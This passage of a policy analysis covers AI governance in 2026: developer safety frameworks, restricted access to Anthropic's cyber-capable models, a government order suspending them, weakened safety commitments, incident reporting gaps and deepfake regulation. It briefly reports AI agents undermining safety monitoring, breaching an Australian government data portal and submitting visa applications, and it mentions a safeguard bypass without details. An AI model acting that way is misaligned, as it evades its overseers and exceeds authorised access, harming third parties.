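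There is a case for some secrecy, because hostile governments could learn from a published benchmark which abilities American officials fear most, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. But the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside can catch an error. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the assessments. Those centres already have secure facilities and staff, so they could do this without the benchmark being published.

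Commons theory explains little of this arrangement. Several agencies share the testing, but none was waiting for another to block a dangerous release, because none had a general power to block releases and the administration did not want such a power.

### How a safety framework works

The worry that a developer might release something dangerous goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The company released it in stages over the next nine months, and no regulator took part. In July 2023 the White House became the first American public body to act, persuading seven companies to promise safety tests before release. Anthropic published the first safety framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks and not to release a model if they could not keep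 its risks below the limits they had set.

The frameworks differ in detail, but most follow the same steps. OpenAI's April 2025 version shows how they work:

1. The company lists the abilities it considers dangerous. OpenAI tracks three: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.
2. It sets thresholds for each ability. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that makes existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" covers one that opens a new route. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
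3. It tests the model, including versions without the usual refusals, because those refusals can hide what the model is able to do.
4. It matches safeguards to the result. A model at "High" needs them before release, and one at "Critical" also needs them during development.
5. Somebody signs off. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can overrule the decision.

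Most of the difficulty lies in interpreting the test results before signing off on a release. One of OpenAI's tests for "High" capability in cybersecurity is whether a model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. If a model succeeds on three of ten practice networks, it is unclear whether it meets that test. The practice networks may be easier than real ones, but an attacker with more time might succeed on six. No formula settles this, so the company's own staff have to decide while a valuable release is on hold.

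Supporters of this system can point out that developers know their models best and can revise a framework faster than Congress can pass a law. They can also cite Anthropic's caution over Claude Opus 4 in 2025. But Anthropic's most consequential decision of 2026 was not based on its framework.

### One model, two kinds of access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company thought it too risky to sell to the public. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said in the model's safety report that its framework did not require this restriction.

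Banks were among the first to react. JPMorgan Chase was one of the original partners, and Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger to their systems. Later that month the White House opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access, partly on security grounds, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Project Glasswing, which began with about 50 partners, still expanded. In June Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

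On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block many requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic said at the launch that Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only Glasswing partners could use it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had judged less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public version.

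Three days later, the Commerce Department issued an order barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing the models. The company could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everybody. The table shows who could use each version during the year and who made that decision.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models | Who decided |
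|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
| June 9 | The public could use Fable 5, and Glasswing partners Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| June 12 | Nobody could use either | Commerce barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled both models |
| June 26 | Selected American organisations could use Mythos 5 | Commerce |
| July 1 | The public could use Fable 5 again | Commerce lifted its order on June 30, and Anthropic restored the model |
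| September | The public could use Fable 5.1, and vetted partners Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, with any government role unpublished |
| November 9 | The public could use Fable 5.2, and approved organisations Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic, with any government role unpublished |

The fullest account of the order is Anthropic's own *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to the statement, the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the weaknesses this exposed were minor, that rival models could find them too, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases.

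Amazon researchers had discovered the problem, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix. A new filter stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, testers in one part of the Commerce Department had a high opinion of safeguards that another part had considered grounds for an emergency order.

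Anthropic's defence only partly answers the government's worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards separate the public from abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell in April. A small failure in those safeguards matters more than it would in a weaker model, even if the first failure discovered does no harm.

According to Just Security, the order was most likely an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce often sends these letters to makers of chips bound for China, but it had never used one to cut off every foreign national from a product.

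OpenAI received no similar order, but at the administration's request it first released its GPT-5.6 model only to government-approved partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). A formally voluntary system can therefore work much like a licensing system when a company has just seen the government disable its rival's product.

### Who chose the approved organisations

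Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners. In late June the government approved the list of American organisations that could return to Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over the remaining partners at home and abroad. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

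The June order lets developers and the government select trusted partners together, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that it sets no criteria for choosing them. In August, the public and much of the industry did not know who the partners were, according to Fortune (2026). Selection has commercial value, since a bank with Mythos can find the flaws in its systems before criminals do, while a smaller competitor without access has to wait. The order asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models "where appropriate", but does not entitle them to access.

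A rejected organisation has no obvious way to appeal. The order states that it creates no enforceable right against the United States, and a private company can turn away most customers without explanation. Anthropic also had little recourse in June, because the export control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual court review. Its executives negotiated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead.

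Anthropic said in a June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By December there were three more proposals to give similar power to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. One of these, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as a formal version of what the administration already does.

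### Companies that changed or broke their own rules

A developer can amend its framework at any time, and several have done so when a rule was about to become burdensome. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered theft by the most sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

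The largest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its original framework's commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. This standard argument against unilateral restraint may be correct, but a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, which is also when competitors are most likely to be racing ahead. Anthropic replaced the promise with regular public reports on risk, which let outsiders criticise a decision but not prevent it.

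Companies have also missed commitments they had not withdrawn. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model, and published one weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge, and Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The same year, xAI finished its framework about three months after its own deadline.

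California's SB 53 has made such lapses a legal matter by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore the law, with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that because OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, the framework also required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI, which wrote the framework, answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods. Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce the law.

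Staff sometimes know about a broken rule before anyone else, but reporting it can be risky. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement.

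The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Nobody outside the company can settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and which policy it broke. A company has a legitimate reason to control confidential information, even when it goes to a safety evaluator. But outside evaluation is less useful if staff cannot tell which conversations could get them fired.

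SB 53 protects staff who assess catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. That list does not include private evaluators, so if Korbak's account is right, the law may not have covered the conversations that led to his dismissal.

### An Australian breach and three months of silence

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On October 20 it described two more cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation.

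In one of the June cases, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI probably owed formal notice to very few public bodies, and perhaps to none. The table sets out those with the clearest claim.

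| Body | Who has to notify it | Why the duty probably did not work here |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's privacy regulator | The organisation that holds the personal data, if a breach is likely to cause serious harm | The duty falls on the portal's operator, which cannot report a breach it doesn't know about |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | The developer, within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident" | The definition mostly requires death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
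| New York's new office for frontier developers | The developer, within 72 hours | The law takes effect only in January 2027 |
| The European Commission's AI Office | The developer, after a serious incident involving one of the most capable models | The harm was outside the EU, and it is unclear whether a minor breach counts as serious |

Privacy law makes whoever holds the data responsible for reporting a breach, because that organisation is usually the first to notice an intrusion. With AI agents, the developer may know first because it can read its own agents' logs, while the victim may see nothing unusual. Frontier model laws put the duty to report on the developer, but legislators wrote them with disasters in mind, so a breach with minor effects can fall below every threshold even if a government urgently wants to know about it.

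Trump's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", but it has no rule that sets a deadline for notification. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, and that a defence official, Emil Michael, will build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches and other failures. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Australian government would not necessarily receive warnings sent through the US system.

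### Promises with dates

The task force also supervises an agreement that six companies signed at the White House in late September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, accepted a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. The plan kept the American system of self-regulation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the plan (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

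In December, each company agreed that by December 31 it would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent committee of its board hold a review. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies will choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, but financial auditors work to standards that the companies they check did not write.

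### What the law requires

The first binding public rules on releasing these models came from the EU in August 2025, six and a half years after OpenAI held back GPT-2. California followed in January 2026 with the first American law.

| Law | In force from | Who is covered | Main duties and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025; the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 computing operations | Assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents; fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
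| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
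| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

The state laws mostly require disclosure. California requires a large developer to explain how it tests for catastrophic risks and decides whether its safeguards are adequate, but it does not limit how dangerous a model can be. The developer sets that limit and can change it, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The law also classifies models by the computing power used to train them, so a company that found a way to build an equally capable model with less computing power could fall below the threshold.

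Developers do not need approval from any of the three states before releasing a model. New York came closest to such a check in June 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Illinois goes further than requiring publication because someone outside the company must audit its conduct. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes these audits as the first that any state has required. A bad audit could embarrass a developer or help a prosecutor, but it does not block a release.

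The European Commission has stronger powers. It can demand information, test a model and, if it finds a serious risk, restrict the model or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market. Most large American developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, though Meta refused. Signatories may release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and they must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

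Even in Europe, the developer makes the first decision. The code asks the developer to send the Commission a safety report by the time the model goes on sale, so officials may first read about the risks on the day the public starts using it.

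## Why did AI-made sexual images draw a faster response than AI-made political ads?

xAI did not need anyone's approval when it let people edit photographs with its chatbot Grok in late December 2025. On X, the social network that xAI also owned, users were soon telling Grok to undress women and girls in pictures that other people had posted. Regulators on three continents opened inquiries within weeks, and before the end of 2026 the EU had banned AI systems that make such images. In the 2026 midterm elections, American campaigns and their supporters spent $187 million promoting ads made with AI, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. No federal rule made them tell voters so.

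Much the same technology makes fake nudes and fake political speeches, and several public bodies could claim responsibility for part of each problem. The states began legislating on both in the same summer, but Congress passed a law only on the sexual images.

| | Sexual images | Political ads |
|---|---|---|
| First prominent warning | December 2017, when the news site Motherboard reported on fake pornographic videos of actresses | April 2018, when BuzzFeed published a fake video of Barack Obama to show what was coming |
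| First rule that bound anyone | Reddit's ban on posting such videos, February 2018 | A Texas law, September 2019 |
| First public body to act | Virginia, whose law took effect in July 2019 | Texas |
| First federal law | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | None by early December 2026 |

### The FEC and the FCC

The FCC can act quickly on AI when its authority is clear. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that used an AI copy of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. Within three weeks, the FCC ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covered AI voices. It later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

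Its power over political ads is less clear. On May 22, 2024, FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel proposed that broadcasters disclose AI-generated content in political ads, both on air and in their public files on such ads. The FEC was already considering a July 2023 request from the consumer group Public Citizen to confirm that malicious deepfakes of candidates break the federal ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" (The Regulatory Review, *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns*, 2024).

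FEC chairman Sean Cooksey objected to Rosenworcel's plan in a letter, arguing that Congress had given the FEC sole authority over disclaimers on federal campaign ads and that her rule would "invade the FEC's jurisdiction" (Cooksey, 2024). He cited a 1988 appeals court decision that stopped the Postal Service from adding its own disclaimer requirements to political mail. He also warned that a new rule a few weeks before the election would confuse campaigns and discourage stations from running ads.

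His vice chair disagreed, writing to Rosenworcel three days later that no single agency had the jurisdiction or capacity to handle the whole issue and that both agencies should write rules within their own fields (Weintraub, 2024). Axios (2024) had warned that week that a race between the agencies could end with no federal requirements.

In July the FCC voted 3–2 along party lines to propose its rule. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the proposal covered only certain services that the FCC regulates, so it would have missed ads on streaming services and social media. Pillsbury also noted that a station that receives an ad through a network may not know whether the advertiser used AI and may have no way to insert a notice.

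On September 19 the FEC declined to write a new rule on AI. Its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation already applies whatever technology a campaign uses. The commission approved that interpretation 5–1, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, from the AAPC, the trade association for political consultants. The AAPC also reports that the chairman considered the interpretation non-binding guidance.

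But the ban is narrow. It bars candidates from pretending to speak for a rival in a damaging way, and bars anyone from pretending to represent a candidate or party to raise money. If a campaign ran a fake video of its opponent confessing to a crime and put its own name on the ad, Public Citizen would call that speaking for the opponent. Opponents of a new rule would answer that nobody has been misled about who paid for the ad. Cooksey's statement on the decision quotes a law firm's comment that the ban "is not a general false statements prohibition." The FEC left such questions to be decided case by case.

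Opponents of a rule on AI political ads said each body should leave the issue to another, as commons theory predicts. Cooksey told the FCC that the matter belonged to the FEC, which closed its own proceeding 15 weeks later. Brendan Carr, a Republican FCC commissioner who had voted against the proposal, cited *Loper Bright* and said that Congress should decide. Communications Daily (2024) reported his statement and a House bill to bar the FCC's rule. Axios (2024) reported in August that bills on AI in elections had passed the Senate Rules Committee but had not reached a vote of the full Senate.

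The theory explains the arguments better than the outcome. The FCC went ahead with its proposal seven weeks after Cooksey's letter, so the dispute over jurisdiction did not stop it. The rule stalled after Trump won the election and made Carr the FCC's chairman. The agencies were not waiting for each other, either. The FCC wanted the work, as Niskanen expected of agencies, and FIRE, a free speech group, accused it of joining a "regulatory land rush". The FEC defended its jurisdiction without using it, which is closer to Wilson's account of agencies that guard their autonomy.

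On May 1, 2025, the FEC fell below the four commissioners it needs for a quorum, and it has since been unable to write rules, investigate complaints or issue fines. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reports that Trump took more than nine months to nominate two commissioners. The Senate Rules Committee approved them, along party lines, only on December 1, 2026, four weeks after the midterms (Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*).

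### State laws, court rulings and platform rules

More than 30 states had passed laws on AI in political ads by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley. Most require a label, and some ban certain deepfakes. Colorado and Washington also require labels in the ad's metadata, the hidden information attached to its file.

Bans on AI-made political ads often apply only shortly before an election. PolitiFact reports that the Texas law covers the last 30 days and that breaking it is a misdemeanour. Citizens for Sanity posted AI ads about the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico months before the election, and the ads got about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), in 2025 the Texas House passed a bill to require disclosure, but it stalled in the state Senate.

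Federal courts have struck down some of the stricter laws on AI-made political ads. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody ad in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. California responded with a law against materially deceptive election content, and Kohls sued. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. The law allowed labelled parody, but the required label would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video. Mendez also struck down a companion law that made large platforms remove such content, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In January 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii struck down that state's law too.

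Enforcement of the remaining laws is at an early stage. OPB (2026) describes Oregon's investigation of Jonathan Lockwood, who posted a series of AI videos while running for a Republican congressional nomination. By the time the report was published in July, he had lost the primary and become the test case for a two-year-old law.

Platforms filled some of the gap. Google began requiring advertisers to disclose digitally altered content in election ads in November 2023, and Meta followed in January 2024. Both rules concern paid ads, so they may not cover a video that a candidate or supporter simply posts. Television stations have less freedom to set rules because the Communications Act forbids them to censor ads from legally qualified candidates, even false ones, though they can refuse ads from outside groups.

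### What voters saw in 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted 33 AI ads and about $20 million in spending on them in May 2026. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 ads and almost $80 million by early September. By October 11 the count had reached 220 videos and more than $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 campaign (Rogelberg 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). These are minimum figures, because the researchers found ads through labels, news reports and their own viewing, and good AI footage can go unnoticed.

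More than 70% of the October videos carried no disclosure, but not all of those were necessarily deceptive. Some used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, while others attributed invented words to real people. An ad from Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Talarico's Republican opponent, showed a fake Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue on God and gender that he never gave.

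Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the ads in the October count, and Deck puts their final share at 90%. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, attributes the difference to Republicans' more favourable view of AI. He also worries that voters will stop believing anything they see, even when it is true.

### The Take It Down Act

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make nude images of her and spread them on Snapchat. Her family spent months trying to have them removed, and succeeded after Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. It passed the Senate unanimously and the House by 409–2, and Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

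The Act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. The Act also gave platforms that host users' content one year to set up a removal process. Since May 2026, platforms have had to take down an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

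Congress put the FTC in charge of enforcing the removal duty and, for this purpose, extended its power to non-profit organisations, which it usually cannot regulate. A platform that ignores removal requests faces the same penalties as one that breaks an FTC rule, more than $50,000 per violation. The Justice Department prosecutes the people who post the images. The two agencies therefore have separate tasks, while the FEC and the FCC had no such clear division of work for political ads.

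Critics objected mainly to the removal duty. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image abuse, supported the new crime but warned that people could use removal requests against lawful content. The Act has no penalty for false requests, and a platform with 48 hours to decide may find it safest to delete the content.

### The Grok episode

The removal duty was still four months from taking effect when Grok's images spread in January 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate included images of people in swimwear and did not determine who had consented, so it is a better measure of how many images Grok made than of how many people were victims.

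| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| January 2 | French ministers; India's technology ministry | The ministers reported images to prosecutors; India gave X 72 hours to respond |
| January 8 | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its records on Grok until the end of the year |
| From January 10 | Indonesia, then Malaysia and the Philippines | Blocked Grok temporarily |
| January 12 | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator | Opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act |
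| January 14 | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation into xAI, and ordered it two days later to stop |
| January 23 | 35 state and territorial attorneys general | Demanded safeguards from xAI in a joint letter |
| January 26 | European Commission | Opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms |
| February 3 | The UK's data protection regulator; French prosecutors | Opened investigations into X and xAI; searched X's Paris offices as part of a wider case |
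| February 17 | Ireland's data protection regulator | Opened an inquiry into X |

While this was going on, X restricted Grok image requests on the network to paying subscribers on January 9. On January 14 it said it would stop Grok on the network from putting real people in revealing clothing. Reporters later found that Grok's separate app still produced such pictures.

Ofcom could do little about the stand-alone Grok app. The Online Safety Act covers services where users encounter each other's content, search services and publishers of pornography. Grok's replies on X appeared in front of other users, so X had duties to assess and reduce the risk. People using a chatbot on their own don't encounter other users' content. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the stand-alone service, and could only consider whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for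 pornography. In February the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

British ministers also had a law ready to use. In June 2025, Parliament had made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026. They backed a new offence of supplying tools designed to make such images, in a crime bill already before Parliament.

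The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, was meant to simplify the Act and delay parts of it, and did not include a ban on AI systems for making non-consensual sexual images. After the Grok episode, the European Parliament and the member states added one, and the amendment took effect in July 2026. Since December 2, 2026, the law has prohibited companies from selling AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards against these uses, so selling a general chatbot can break the law even if it isn't advertised as a "nudification" app. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue.

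### How well the theory fits

The response in early 2026 looks like the rush of strict, overlapping rules that Buzbee expected after a crisis. British, Irish and European Commission officials were all investigating X over the same pictures. The EU ban is the best example, because it went from nothing to law in seven months and carries the AI Act's highest fines.

But most of the activity in January consisted of investigations under existing laws by bodies that clearly had power over X, a situation Buzbee excluded from his theory. The American and British statutes also predate the Grok episode, which came eight months after the Take It Down Act and made British ministers hurry with an offence that Parliament had already approved. A single crisis cannot explain why Congress had by then acted on images but not on ads.

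The theory better explains what the fast response left out. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to make two fakes of Elena, a candidate for office, one showing her naked and the other showing her taking a bribe.

| Where Elena is running | The nude image | The bribe video |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Posting it is a federal crime, and a platform must remove it when she asks | No federal law on AI applies; she can sue for defamation, and some states require a label or ban the video near an election |
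| United Kingdom | Making it is a crime | Publishing it may break an old law against false claims about a candidate's personal conduct |
| European Union | The chatbot's developer must have reasonable safeguards against it | A campaign that publishes it must disclose that it is fake, under the AI Act |

American law also leaves gaps on sexual images. The Take It Down Act does not punish a person who makes a fake nude of an adult and keeps it private. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, so many of Grok's bikini pictures would fall outside it. Its removal duty applies to platforms for content from their users, so it probably does not cover a stand-alone chatbot. The British law had a similar gap.

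### Other explanations for the difference

The First Amendment is the most obvious alternative explanation. American courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court held that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. State supreme courts, by contrast, have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. The offence Congress created in the Take It Down Act also excludes images that are a matter of public concern, an exception that would cover much of a political campaign.

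This explains well what happened to California's ban. It explains the lack of a federal label less well, because the Supreme Court upheld disclaimer rules for political ads in *Citizens United* (2010), a decision Weintraub relied on. More than 30 state legislatures also decided that the First Amendment left them room to act.

Wide agreement on the harm helped the Take It Down Act, as the votes show. But many people also distrust AI in politics. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that such ads may backfire on the candidates who use them, and Texas and California have passed laws against political deepfakes. Klobuchar, one of the two senators behind the Take It Down Act, also sponsored a bill against deceptive AI in federal elections, which cleared the Rules Committee but went no further. Cruz, the other, introduced the Take It Down Act in the same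 month that he and three other Republican senators wrote to Rosenworcel about her plan, in a letter Carr (2024) cited in his dissent. Cruz was willing to regulate AI-made images, and the parties disagreed less about whether deepfakes are harmful than about whether officials should police what campaigns publish.

It also mattered that the sexual images had identifiable victims. A senator could help Elliston Berry, name her in a speech and take the credit, which removed one of the obstacles Buzbee described. Talarico was just as identifiable, but he was a candidate with money and an audience, and he answered Paxton's ad with his own video. A deceptive ad also harms the voters who believe it, but they have no reason to complain.

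Legislators have reasons of their own both to restrict AI-made political ads and to allow them. They are likely targets of political deepfakes, which may be why so many states acted. Talarico had tried to ban them as a state legislator. Legislators also run campaigns that can use AI ads, and by 2026 Republicans were using them far more than Democrats. That imbalance came too late to explain the 2024 votes, but it gives Republicans a reason to leave things as they are.

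The FEC's condition has little to do with AI, which makes it better evidence of self-interest. Former commissioners and practitioners told NOTUS that neither Trump nor Congress had much interest in an FEC that does more than publish records. Congress has ignored dozens of the commission's unanimous recommendations under both parties. If the Senate confirms the two nominees, the FEC will have two Republicans and two Democrats, and any new rule will need all four votes.

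## How far can standards bodies, insurers and courts fill the gaps?

While the FEC was short of commissioners in 2026, Google and Meta decided what political advertisers had to disclose on their platforms, but those rules applied only to their customers. Standards bodies, insurers and courts can also settle questions that regulators leave open, and their decisions affect people who had no say in them.

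### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

A standards body can't punish anyone for ignoring its documents. They become binding when someone with more power adopts them:

- A buyer can write a standard into a contract, much as card networks make the providers of payment agents follow network rules.
- A government can buy or fund only what meets it. Federal agencies generally buy cloud services that meet security controls NIST wrote, and the 2026 policy on DNA screening requires researchers' suppliers to use software that NIST has verified.
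- A legislature can refer to it in a law. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI.
- A court can treat it as evidence of reasonable care, the level of caution the law expects of a sensible person or company.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed the forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply radios, but a federal appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Following an industry standard therefore gives a company a good defence but not a complete one, and ignoring the standard makes its conduct harder to defend.

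### Agent standards at NIST

CAISI announced its AI agent initiative on February 17, 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three parts: helping industry write standards and leading in international bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity. The announcement invited comments on security until March 9, and on how agents should identify themselves and prove their authority until April 2.

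An identity standard would help banks recognise their customers' AI agents. But NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page (2026) describes the agency's own output as voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards. In *NIST AI Agent Standards* (2026), the law firm Pillsbury told financial institutions that by taking part early they might shape the standards before these influenced procurement requirements and supervisory actions. If Pillsbury is right, banking regulators could end up enforcing standards that the industry wrote.

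The companies with the most at stake have joined standards work early. In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block gave some of their agent software to a new Agentic AI Foundation, which the non-profit Linux Foundation hosts. Its leading members at launch were those three companies, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. They understand agents better than almost anyone else, but none of them represents customers like Dana, whose agent spent $1,900 on a laptop. Consumer groups can send comments to NIST, but few can afford the engineers needed to follow a technical standard for a year or more.

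### Hospital guidance

The Joint Commission, a private non-profit, inspects and accredits American hospitals. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, accepts its accreditation as proof that a hospital meets most of the conditions for payment. Accreditation is legally voluntary, but few hospitals could easily do without it or a similar approval.

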